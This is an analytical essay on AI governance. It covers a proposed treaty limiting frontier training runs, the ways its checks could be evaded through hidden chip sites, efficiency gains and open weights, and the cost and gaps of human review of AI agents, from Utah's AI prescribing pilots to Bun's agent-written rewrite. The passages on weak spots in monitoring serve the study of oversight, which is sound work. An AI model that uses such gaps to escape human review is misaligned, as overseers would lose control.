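*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes the most demanding use of such evidence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues presented it at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything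 like today's methods. They want governments to prevent it until people know how to make it safe, which could take decades. The proposed checks may still interest readers who find this too pessimistic, since a milder rule on frontier training would need many of them.

The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total and require approval and monitoring for runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Two models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, used about four and five times the upper limit, respectively. People could still use existing models.

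The agreement would also ban some research, because better methods let developers do more with the same number of operations. The ban would cover work that advances towards superintelligence or makes compliance with the rules harder to verify. Self-driving cars and other specialised applications would remain legal.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of the council that governs it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They therefore want almost every state to join. The coalition would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure, and impose economic sanctions on states that refuse.

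A ban on training runs above a set limit is an extreme form of oversight of development, because governments decide whether a run may happen at all. Breaches of a flat ban are easier to identify than breaches of a duty to supervise training well, since any run above the limit is a breach. Under a duty to supervise, an inspector would have to judge whether the people in charge had understood the test results and felt free to stop the run.

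### How inspectors would check it

The checks start with chips, because few companies can make the most advanced ones. Governments would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. They would find existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory declarations, data on power consumption, intelligence work and tips from whistleblowers. They could also demand inspections of suspicious sites. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

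Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing, starting with whether they were training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips to report this, but until those exist, inspectors would need continuing physical access. For medium-sized training runs, inspectors would also check that the developer used only approved methods. A new algorithm would be a sign that someone had done forbidden research.

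Research doesn't need a large building, so the agreement would rely on watching people. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. This monitoring would be much more intrusive than counting chips, and it could miss forbidden ideas, which a scientist can have without leaving any trace.

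### Where the checks could fail

A secret site is the obvious danger. An H100 running at half its top speed for low-precision arithmetic performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a thousand of them could reach the upper limit in roughly 12 days. They would cost about $31 million at the prices above and use little more electricity than a medium-sized factory. A government could hide such a site much more easily than the sites where companies train the largest models, which need far more chips. Scher and colleagues believe that large secret state facilities probably don't exist yet but may appear as governments start to see AI as a strategic asset.

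A limit on operations also weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. The table uses that rate to show how long 16 H100s, the largest group allowed outside monitored sites, would need to train a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today. It does not account for practical obstacles such as limited memory.

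| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1 day |

After a little more than four years, the model would need fewer than 10²² operations, and no one would have to approve it. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues consider that undesirable and perhaps impossible, and it is their main reason for restricting research. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, equaled about two years of normal improvement. A system that counts chips would also not detect an approach that needs far less computation.

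Once a developer openly releases a model by publishing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with suitable computers can copy, run and further train it. The developer cannot shut down those copies, which is why the words "within their control" matter so much in the Paris Declaration. People can also remove an open model's safeguards. The companies that signed in Paris acknowledge this risk and the importance of addressing it, but promise no specific action. Inspectors can look for the large groups of chips needed to run many copies at once, but not for a single copy on a private machine.

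Finally, limits on training come too late once a dangerous model exists. Scher and colleagues say governments would then also need more invasive measures to control how people use models. The same applies if a model can automate much of AI research, since it could find more efficient methods that make the limits ineffective. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that their plan would work if governments adopted it then, but warned that technical progress could make it obsolete. Some recent progress already comes from letting models compute for longer when they answer, which limits on training don't restrict.

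### What the proposal concedes

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the agreement the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would lose money. Inspectors might also leak secrets, and governments could abuse the power to track researchers and control computing centres. Scher and colleagues reply that a race to superintelligence would concentrate far more power, perhaps in fewer than ten people. Only people who expect superintelligence soon will find this persuasive. For anyone else, the agreement would mean a definite loss of freedom now in exchange for protection against a danger that may never come.

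They also concede that neither Washington nor Beijing is worried enough to sign. They suggest building up in stages, starting with transparency and measures to increase trust, as in earlier arms control. The US–China channel could be a first step, though the later steps look unlikely because Trump refuses to accept strong regulation.

A signatory could openly leave the agreement and start training immediately, because its chips would still exist. Destroying the chips and the chip factories would give other countries perhaps a decade to respond, but it would also end the use of today's AI. The proposal by Scher and colleagues keeps the chips and relies on sanctions, followed by unspecified "other means" of disrupting a project if sanctions fail. Leaders who suspected a secret project elsewhere might also leave the agreement to build superintelligence first.

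### How often inspectors must succeed

Verification can deter cheating without being perfect. Take the race in which the follower earns 0.4 if both sides obey a safety rule, 0.2 if there is no rule, and about 0.6 if it cheats without being caught. Let q be the chance that inspectors catch it in time for the leader to respond, and suppose that the only punishment is the collapse of the agreement. Cheating then earns the follower, on average,

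0.2q + 0.6(1 − q),

which is less than 0.4 if q is more than one half. A system that misses four cheats in ten could be good enough.

Inspectors alone cannot make a state that is behind in AI keep to an agreement if it regards its rival's success as no better than a disaster. Such a state loses nothing if the agreement collapses, so even a small chance of cheating successfully is attractive.

Timing matters as much as the rate of detection. Detecting a thousand-chip training run after two weeks is no help if the run finished after 12 days. Inspectors would have to find the chips before anyone used them, so the register of chips would be more useful than inspecting a site that is already under suspicion.

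### Twenty developers or a million employers

A minimum standard for frontier developers might require them to report large training runs, give evaluators access, keep protected logs and prove that they can shut down their models. The alternative is to require human oversight of every AI decision worldwide, including those on loans, job applications and insurance claims.

If the world has 20 frontier developers, posting ten inspectors permanently at each would take 200 people. Suppose also that one country has a million organisations that use AI to make decisions about people, and that checking each one takes two working days. An inspector who works 220 days a year can check 110, so checking them all every year would take about 9,100 inspectors. Ninety-one inspectors could check 1% a year, which means an organisation would be checked once a century on average.

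| | Minimum standard for frontier developers | Duty covering every AI decision |
|---|---|---|
| States that must take part | Those with frontier developers or many advanced chips | All |
| Organisations to check | Perhaps 20, plus a search for hidden sites | Millions |
| What inspectors look for | Training runs, tests, logs, shutdown | Whether people really review decisions |
| Gain from cheating | Possibly a lead in the most powerful technology | The wages of some reviewers |
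| Who bears the harm | Possibly everyone | Mostly people in the same country |

The narrow standard is far cheaper to check, but governments would be much more tempted to break it. An employer that skips its reviews saves some wages, and a modest fine can outweigh that. A fine won't deter a government that expects a secret training run to give it a lasting military advantage. Enforcement would therefore also require a search for undeclared chips, which could easily cost more than the 200 inspectors.

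The broad duty of human oversight hardly needs international inspectors, because each government can act on complaints from its own people. A treaty covering every AI decision would use up diplomatic effort on cases governments can handle themselves.

The narrow standard does not help someone wrongly refused a loan, though. The range of models it should cover also changes over time. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling, the number of companies that can match today's most advanced models will grow from a handful to hundreds. Negotiators will have to decide whether the standard covers only the most advanced models at any given time, releasing older ones from the rules, or covers every model above a fixed level of danger, and therefore more companies every year. The first option keeps inspection cheap. The second is safer if the danger depends on what a model can do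 rather than how it ranks against its competitors.

### Sovereignty

States may refuse to let foreigners inspect laboratories that matter to their security. They have reason to fear theft, because a stolen copy of a model's weights is worth as much as the original. But rivals have accepted inspections before. From 1988 to 2001, American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspectors could check for banned missiles leaving the plants without learning everything about how the plants worked. Similarly, inspectors could count AI chips and measure their use without reading a company's code.

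The comparison with missile inspections is limited because a missile has to leave the factory by rail, while a trained model can be sent over a cable. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor the computation itself, which brings them closer to the other side's secrets. The two sides could reduce this risk by having their engineers build the monitoring equipment together, so that neither had to trust a device made by its rival alone.

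A stronger objection is that a treaty normally binds only the states that consent to it, yet Scher and colleagues want theirs enforced worldwide, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. Members can lawfully refuse to sell chips to countries that don't join, but the UN Charter allows them to attack those countries' data centres only in self-defence or with the Security Council's permission. The United States and China could veto that permission, so the treaty would in practice be hardest to enforce against the two countries that matter most.

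### Smaller states

Countries without frontier developers have other reasons to distrust a pact between the United States and China. Its governing council would begin with two members, and smaller states might have to accept limits on chips without any say in them. At the Bridgetown summit, Mottley complained that small states often cannot influence the rules that affect them. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at a UN dialogue on AI in July had never taken part in any discussion of the subject.

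Small states could have a voice without each having a veto. The two leading powers could negotiate the rules on training, which directly concern few other states, while a wider body decided who gets access to models, evaluations and incident reports. Small states can also contribute evidence that the large ones lack, such as failures that appear only in Creole and that an English test at a Californian laboratory would miss. According to allAfrica, a UN scientific panel found that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, and it recommended that countries test models in their own languages.

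Mottley also wants sales to be conditional on a "kill switch" that would let a government cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. This is feasible for models that the company runs on its own computers, because the company can block a country's customers in minutes. But it wouldn't protect a Barbadian bank from an agent that somebody launched in another country, since that agent doesn't need a Barbadian subscription. Mottley agreed that the laboratory should have to pay in that case, which would require courts that can force a foreign company to do so. The Paris Declaration recognises the need for clear liability when harm crosses borders but leaves the rules to governments.

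Barbados has little power to impose conditions alone, because a seller could leave so small a market. Sellers would find it harder to ignore a group of countries that bought AI together. Macron made a similar proposal on a larger scale, arguing that companies should have to agree to the Paris principles before entering a market. If the EU and Japan adopted that rule, it would apply to American and Chinese developers without their governments' consent, but only for the models they chose to sell there, not for those they kept for their own use.

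Participants in Bridgetown also proposed regional pools of computing power, which would let poorer countries run their own tests. This would cost little compared with training a frontier model, and a country that can test a model would not have to rely on the seller's word. But the draft agreement would require the chips in those pools to be in monitored facilities, so even countries that don't want to build a frontier model would have to admit inspectors.

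## How much does human review slow work done by AI?

Keeping a person involved in an AI system's work takes time. How much this slows a job depends on how much of it stays with people and how fast the AI does the rest. Let h now stand for the share of the original working time that must stay human, and suppose AI does everything else k times faster. A job that used to take one day then takes h + (1 − h)/k days, so it speeds up by a factor of

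1/(h + (1 − h)/k).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers that divide a calculation among several processors.

Suppose an analyst needs 40 hours to write a market report, and AI works 50 times faster. If the analyst must still do 20% of the work, that part takes 8 hours, the AI does the rest in 38 minutes, and the report is finished about 4.6 times faster. If the analyst must do only 5%, the report takes about 2.8 hours, which is 14.5 times faster.

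| AI's speed compared with a person | Total time with 8 human hours | Total time with 2 human hours | Human share of the time in the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 24 hours | 21 hours | 10% |
| 10 times | 11.2 hours | 5.8 hours | 34% |
| 50 times | 8.6 hours | 2.8 hours | 72% |
| 500 times | 8.1 hours | 2.1 hours | 96% |

The analyst's two hours stay the same in every row of the table, but they slow the job more as AI gets faster. When AI is twice as fast as a person, giving it those two hours of work as well would shorten the job from 21 hours to 20. When it is 500 times as fast, the job would shrink from about two hours to five minutes. The temptation to drop review therefore grows as AI improves, even if reviewers work as quickly as ever. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI expects something similar in its own laboratory, where the tasks that are hardest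 to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

The formula describes a single job from start to finish. A firm with many separate jobs can let the AI start the next one while a person reviews the last, and it can hire more reviewers. If each review takes two hours, one person can review 20 jobs in a 40-hour week and ten people can review 200. For an insurer with thousands of unrelated claims, the main cost of review is therefore wages. Extra reviewers help much less in a research project where each step depends on the result of the one before.

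Jobs also wait for a reviewer to become free. Suppose outputs arrive at random and a review takes ten minutes on average. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from arrival to decision is ten minutes divided by the share of time the reviewer is idle. That is 20 minutes if she is busy half the time, 100 minutes if she is busy 90% of the time, and 200 minutes at 95%. Keeping reviewers constantly busy saves wages but causes the longest delays. Work that an agent finishes at six in the evening also waits 15 hours for a reviewer who starts at nine the next morning.

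### Choosing what to review

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions on a job, such as opening files, changing code and sending messages, and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one.

| What the person checks | Human time | What gets past her |
|---|---|---|
| Every action, before it happens | 8.3 hours | Errors she doesn't notice |
| The riskiest 5%, before they happen | 25 minutes | Errors in actions that nobody classed as risky |
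| A random 2% | 10 minutes | Nearly all individual errors, though not a high error rate |
| Only the finished work | Perhaps 30 minutes | Harm that nobody can undo |

Checking only risky actions saves the most time for the least loss of protection, if someone can say in advance which actions are risky. Deleting data, spending money and writing to people outside the company are easy to list, but an agent can also do damage through a series of steps that each look harmless. Checking a random sample avoids this gap and gives an unbiased estimate of how often the agent goes wrong, but it misses most individual mistakes. Using all three of the faster methods together would take 65 minutes, about an eighth of the time needed to approve everything.

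Some users of coding agents have already stopped approving every action. CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community* summarises figures showing that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, so they seem to have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. The figures don't show whether they catch as many errors as before, or whether they give the agent different work.

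The agent also stops on its own to ask questions, and on the most complex tasks it does so more than twice as often as people interrupt it. These pauses add little delay because they happen only when the agent is unsure, but this also means the agent doesn't ask when it is confident and wrong.

### Prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah allowed an AI from Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

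To estimate the review work, assume that each patient gets one prescription and each review takes five minutes. Assume also that the service later gains 200 new patients a week and the physician samples 10% of them. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives about the same sampling rate for another Utah pilot, in which an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions.

| Stage | Prescriptions reviewed | Physician's time | Does the patient wait? |
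|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | 100 | 8.3 hours in total | Yes |
| Review afterwards | 400 | 33.3 hours in total | No |
| Weekly sample | 20 of 200 | 1.7 hours a week | No |

Reviewing a prescription after it is issued instead of before spares the patient the wait, but takes the physician just as long. Reviewing only a sample saves labour, since reviewing all 200 patients at five minutes each would take 16.7 hours a week. It also lowers the cost, which matters because Nolla charges $4.99 a month. A five-minute review by a physician who costs $150 an hour comes to $12.50, but with a 10% sample the average cost falls to $1.25 per patient.

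From the second stage on, the physician can no longer stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it. If the software chose a cream that a pregnant woman should avoid, she might use it for several days before anyone called her. In the third stage, physicians review only a sample of one prescription in ten. If the AI is wrong for 2% of patients, four people a week get the wrong treatment, and the sample includes one of them about every two and a half weeks. If a faulty update raised the error rate to 20%, the next sample would almost certainly contain an error, but about 40 patients would already be affected. A rise from 2% to 4% could go unnoticed for months.

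The early stages can't establish whether the AI is safe either. After 100 prescriptions without an error, the true error rate could still be about 3%, and a problem that affects one patient in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing among the first 500.

Other safeguards make up for some of this. The system must pass a case to a doctor if it can't confidently choose a treatment, according to *Utah Clears World's First Autonomous (Acne) Prescriptions without Doctors*, a news summary reposted by Responsibility2nd (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's 12-month *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. In the same news summary, John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, argues that such tools shouldn't practise medicine autonomously at all. Review afterwards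 seems a reasonable risk for an acne cream, which a patient can stop using, but it would be much harder to defend for a drug that can do serious harm with the first dose.

Nolla's stages end after a fixed number of patients, whereas Utah has also required companies to meet performance standards before moving to the next stage. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) requires Doctronic to show consistent safety before its physicians stop approving each renewal. For a pilot by a company called Legion, the department requires the AI to agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which the physicians review beforehand, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards.

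Such thresholds can prolong full review considerably. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in its first five months, and the company's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Legion's standard would have kept a system with that record in the first stage. But not every disagreement is dangerous. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, after about three months, when a practitioner still had to authorise every request, the company had rated the disagreements it reported as ranging from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had left most of those measurements to later stages, so a cautious start also delays the evidence needed to judge what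 is lost by being cautious.

### One engineer and a million lines of code

A firm can cut human review of software a great deal when machines can do much of the checking. Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, had 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, expected a rewrite in another language to take a small team a full year, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* In 2026 Sumner supervised AI agents that rewrote it in Rust in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun, and the agents ran largely on an unreleased version of Anthropic's own model, as Sumner discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026).

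In calendar time, the rewrite was about 33 times faster than Sumner's estimate for a small team. If that team had three members working 220 days a year, Sumner's 11 days were 1.7% of the human labour it would have needed. Both comparisons depend on Sumner's estimate for a project that nobody carried out, and programmers usually underestimate how long rewrites take.

No person could have read the result in that time. Vaughan (2026) describes it as a million-line rewrite, which would take 2,000 hours to read at 500 lines an hour, or about a working year. Full human review would have taken up the year that the agents saved. Instead, the agents corrected their code until it passed the compiler, which translates code and rejects many kinds of mistake. The code then had to pass Bun's existing tests. Willison (2026) adds that Sumner also used trial runs and "adversarial review", in which some agents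 look for faults in other agents' work.

The new code passed 99.8% of the tests. Programmers outside the project then counted 13,365 "unsafe" blocks in it, passages where Rust's protection against memory errors is partly switched off and the programmer has to vouch for the code. Such a block isn't necessarily a bug, and one would expect many in a close translation from Zig. But Sumner had wanted the rewrite partly because of crashes, and the tests could not show that all these passages were safe. Checking each one for ten minutes would take more than 2,200 hours. The project may only have postponed some of the review it seemed to save.

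Bun was also unusually easy to check by machine, because the agents started from a working version and could compare their results with it. A new product has no earlier version to compare with, so people have to judge more of the work themselves.

The balance is less favourable for everyday programming. The investor Tunguz cites a Stack Overflow survey in which 45% of developers said that debugging AI-generated code takes longer than writing it themselves, and 66% complained of code that is almost right. These are developers' impressions rather than measured times, but almost-right code takes a long time to review.

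### AI research

OpenAI published a second report on its own research in November 2026. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents working without human intervention completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed what they delegated, so the rise could reflect better choices of task as well as better models. EconoTimes reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

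These rates allow a rough estimate of the time saved. Suppose every task takes a researcher three hours by hand, that she spends half an hour writing the request and checking the result, and that she does the task herself whenever the agent fails.

| Work delegated | Agent's success rate | Researcher's average time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-to-four-hour tasks, March | 23% | 2.8 hours | 1.1 times |
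| Two-to-four-hour tasks, October | 46% | 2.1 hours | 1.4 times |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 1.1 hours | 2.7 times |
| Code for running models | 25% | 2.8 hours | 1.1 times |

Delegating a task saves time if the success rate multiplied by the time the task takes by hand exceeds the time spent writing the request and checking the result. In this example, failed work wastes more time than review takes. Eliminating the half hour would save less time per task than raising the success rate from 46% to 79%, which would save an hour.

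The estimate is too pessimistic in one respect, because a researcher can often get a stuck agent working again with a hint. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Some of those tasks would presumably have failed without it, so the time spent supervising them also helped complete them.

Researchers have less time to supervise each hour of agent work than they did, though. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. By October, the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI. At that rate, a researcher who spent all eight hours watching her agents would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of agent work, compared with 19 in August if the two figures are comparable. The real figure must be much lower, because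 researchers have other work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest spending on agents at up to $23,000 a day.

AI agents can save researchers' time by asking for approval only at the end of a task. The Rundown AI describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude, the company's model, diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. The engineer makes one decision instead of dozens, but has to rely on the agent's own tests. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of the research AI performs and how well people oversee their agents' actions. Without a measure of oversight, outsiders can't tell whether a laboratory is faster because its agents are better or because people review less of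 their work.

The effect on research as a whole is much smaller than a speed-up of 50. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides an outside estimate. Anthropic gave the evaluator extensive access but redacted most of the evidence that the evaluator found most informative. According to The Rundown AI, the central figure is that Anthropic's models improved on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. If that were the speed-up of research as a whole, the formula implies that the parts AI hasn't accelerated made up about half of the original time. Review is only one of those parts. Researchers also choose what to study and wait for chips to finish experiments, so removing every human check would not come close to doubling the pace again.

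### When review saves time

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. According to The Rundown AI, it withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others. Checking the argument before building on it would have taken less work than the repairs.

Suppose an agent's project has ten steps of two hours each, and every step builds on the last, so a mistake ruins all the work that follows. If a person reviews the work only at the end, the agent has to redo everything from the first faulty step. If she spends six minutes checking each step, she adds an hour in total, but the agent has to redo only the step that went wrong. The table covers the case in which she catches every mistake and the agent gets the step right the second time.

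| Chance of a mistake in each step | Extra time with one check at the end | Extra time with a check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8 hours | 2.0 hours |
| 1% | 1.1 hours | 1.2 hours |

At a 5% error rate, the project finishes almost three hours sooner with the frequent checks, but at 1% they no longer save time. They would also be much less useful if she missed half the mistakes. The same is true if the agent needed two minutes per step instead of two hours, because it could then redo the whole project in 20 minutes. Early review saves the most time where mistakes are common or where redoing the work is slow however fast the AI is, as with a laboratory experiment or a training run that occupies chips for weeks. A trial run, like the one Sumner used for Bun, applies the same idea to repetitive work. An engineer who finds a bad translation rule in the first few files doesn't have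 to look for it in thousands.

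## Do oversight laws delay products and reduce innovation?

Before a company can sell a hiring tool under a law like the EU's AI Act, it must build a stop button, check its training data, test and document the system, and work out what the law means. Critics and defenders of such laws usually argue about the total cost, but a law could be expensive even if its human oversight rules added little to that total.

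### The 2021 cost study

The main cost study of the AI Act, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), gives a separate figure for human oversight. The researchers prepared their estimates for the European Commission before the law had a final text. They estimated what five planned requirements would add per year for a hypothetical AI system that cost €170,000 to develop.

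| Requirement | Yearly cost per system | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | 9% |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 | 15% |
| Information for users | €3,627 | 12% |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | 27% |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | 37% |
| Total | €29,277 | 100% |

The oversight figure consists of €6,400 for a tenth of a data scientist's working time, €500 for software, and 27 hours of other staff work at €32 an hour. The researchers admitted that they had to guess a lot, because they did not know how many existing systems lacked adequate oversight, what would count as meaningful oversight, or whether firms would have to redesign their products.

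At €32 an hour, €6,400 pays for 200 hours a year, enough to check 4,000 decisions at three minutes each. The estimate is therefore plausible for monitoring a system, but far too low for a busy employer that has a person approve every rejection. Most experts at one of the study's workshops also thought €32 was too little for AI specialists. At twice that rate, oversight would cost about €15,000.

Even that is small compared with the cost of a quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to show that it develops its products properly. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company of 100 people without one would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and take a first product through assessment, plus €71,400 a year. Part of this is for outside auditors, whom the provider of a hiring tool doesn't need under the final Act because it can assess its own system. The yearly sum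 includes €62,400 for "oversight", which here means an employee who maintains the quality system rather than someone who supervises the AI.

The study left out the cost of reaching the market late, though it acknowledged that this cost was major. If a product would earn €20,000 a month, a six-month delay would cost €120,000, about 15 times the estimate for human oversight. The study's cost figures are therefore weak evidence about whether the law slows products down.

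### Where the €31 billion came from

Much of the public dispute has been about a far larger estimate from Mueller (2021). *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the proposed law. In its press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, the center added that a small or medium-sized firm could face costs of up to €400,000 for a high-risk system.

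Mueller took his figures from the Commission's study, and CEPS, the think tank that led that study, objected. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021) explains that €29,277 is about 17% of the hypothetical system's value, and that Mueller had probably applied this 17% to all AI spending in the EU. The arithmetic is consistent with this, since the study's higher forecast of EU investment for 2021 to 2025 totals €182 billion, and 17.2% of that is €31 billion.

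But the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total, and many firms already do part of what the law requires. After both corrections, the study's estimate for those five years is €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion with certification. If human oversight still made up 27% of the cost, it would account for about €640 million of the lower figure.

The €400,000 figure looks like the highest estimate for setting up a quality management system and maintaining it for a year. A firm that already had such a system would pay much less.

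CEPS was defending its own work, and conceded that other researchers might reasonably dispute the 10%. If 30% of systems turned out to be high-risk, the €2.4 billion would triple but still be less than a quarter of Mueller's figure. In *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson criticised both the Commission's analysis and Mueller's.

Despite all this, the €31 billion figure still appears in the headline of *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article by Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), the head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE. Her main argument, which doesn't depend on the figure, is that makers of machines and medical devices already struggle with the cost of existing rules, and that there is no evidence of harm to justify tight oversight of them.

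### What the 2026 amendments save

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments that it expected to save about €297 million to €433 million. The European Parliament and Council of the EU later adopted them in a modified form. A European Parliament briefing gives an upper figure of €429.5 million a year. It estimates that €222.75 million would come from dropping the duty to make sure that staff know enough about AI, €68 million to €204 million from later dates for the high-risk rules, and €2.5 million from lighter rules for medium-sized firms.

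None of these savings come from weaker oversight requirements, since the wording of Article 14 didn't change. The later dates do postpone the cost of human oversight, but the estimate doesn't separate that cost from the cost of the other high-risk duties. The savings will probably be smaller than planned because the legislators softened the staff training duty instead of dropping it.

Press reports made the breakdown harder to follow. Eunews (2025) attributed at least €225 million in savings to simpler documentation, but that is almost exactly the sum of the training and medium-sized-firm items. For scale, the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimates that the whole package of digital reforms could save up to €5 billion by 2029.

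The Commission did not do a separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. It also acknowledged that several costs could be higher than it estimated in its original assessment of the Act.

### Not knowing what the law requires

A developer who doesn't know what will count as effective oversight may delay building the controls or end up building them twice. According to *Regulation 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the delays that led the EU to postpone the high-risk duties had already made compliance more burdensome than expected. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, estimates that a company needs 6 to 12 months to implement one technical standard, and counts about 35 planned for the Act. Companies can work on several at once, but small firms have few people to do it.

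For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and Britain whose employers use AI in their core business. Five described confusion about what the AI Act would mean for them, and 11 complained of a lack of standards for trustworthy AI. But 13 said that companies were rushing to adopt AI without considering the risks properly, and five worried that fines were too low or ineffective. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, so the numbers don't represent industry as a whole. The interviews suggest, though, that people who want clearer rules don't necessarily want fewer rules.

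It is also unclear how a firm would prove that it complies with human oversight requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments with real overseers, which take a lot of resources. A company could confirm in an afternoon that its hiring tool has an override button. Finding out whether recruiters use the button when they should would take tests with planted errors, repeated for different workplaces. The €7,764 figure in the 2021 study does not include such tests. A regulator that required them would get better evidence, but products would launch later.

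### Apps after the GDPR

Because the AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet, the best evidence about innovation comes from the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019, recording every quarter which were available, how many ratings each had received and roughly how often people had installed it.

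Before the law, about 100,000 apps disappeared from the store each quarter. The number jumped to 600,000 in the second quarter of 2018, and by the end of the year the store had lost about a third of its apps. Most of these hardly mattered to users, since the apps that left around that time had a combined market share of only 3.3%.

The number of new apps fell by 47%, which may have mattered more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, and new apps' share of total use fell by 45%. Janßen and colleagues conclude that many of the missing apps would have been popular, which suggests that developers could not tell in advance which apps would succeed. They estimate from an economic model that consumers eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps, before counting any gain in privacy.

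In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

The study's main weakness is that it has no control group. The GDPR protects people in the EU wherever the developer is based, so developers everywhere had reason to react. Within a year, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with 38% to 50% of apps from six countries outside the EU. This could mean that the law affected apps worldwide, or that something else did.

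Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) proposed that Google's own removals were another cause of the drop in apps in its store. Google announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, and it was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day, well before the GDPR applied, and Apple's store had no comparable drop in its total number of apps. Downloads from Google's store rose by about 16% over the year.

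The Oxford researchers make a good case that the study overstates how many apps left because of the law. Their suggestion that Google's changes to its review process and search may explain the fall in new apps is less convincing, because Janßen and colleagues show that the number of new apps also halved in Apple's store. But a maturing market might have slowed both stores, and the numbers began to fall before the law took effect.

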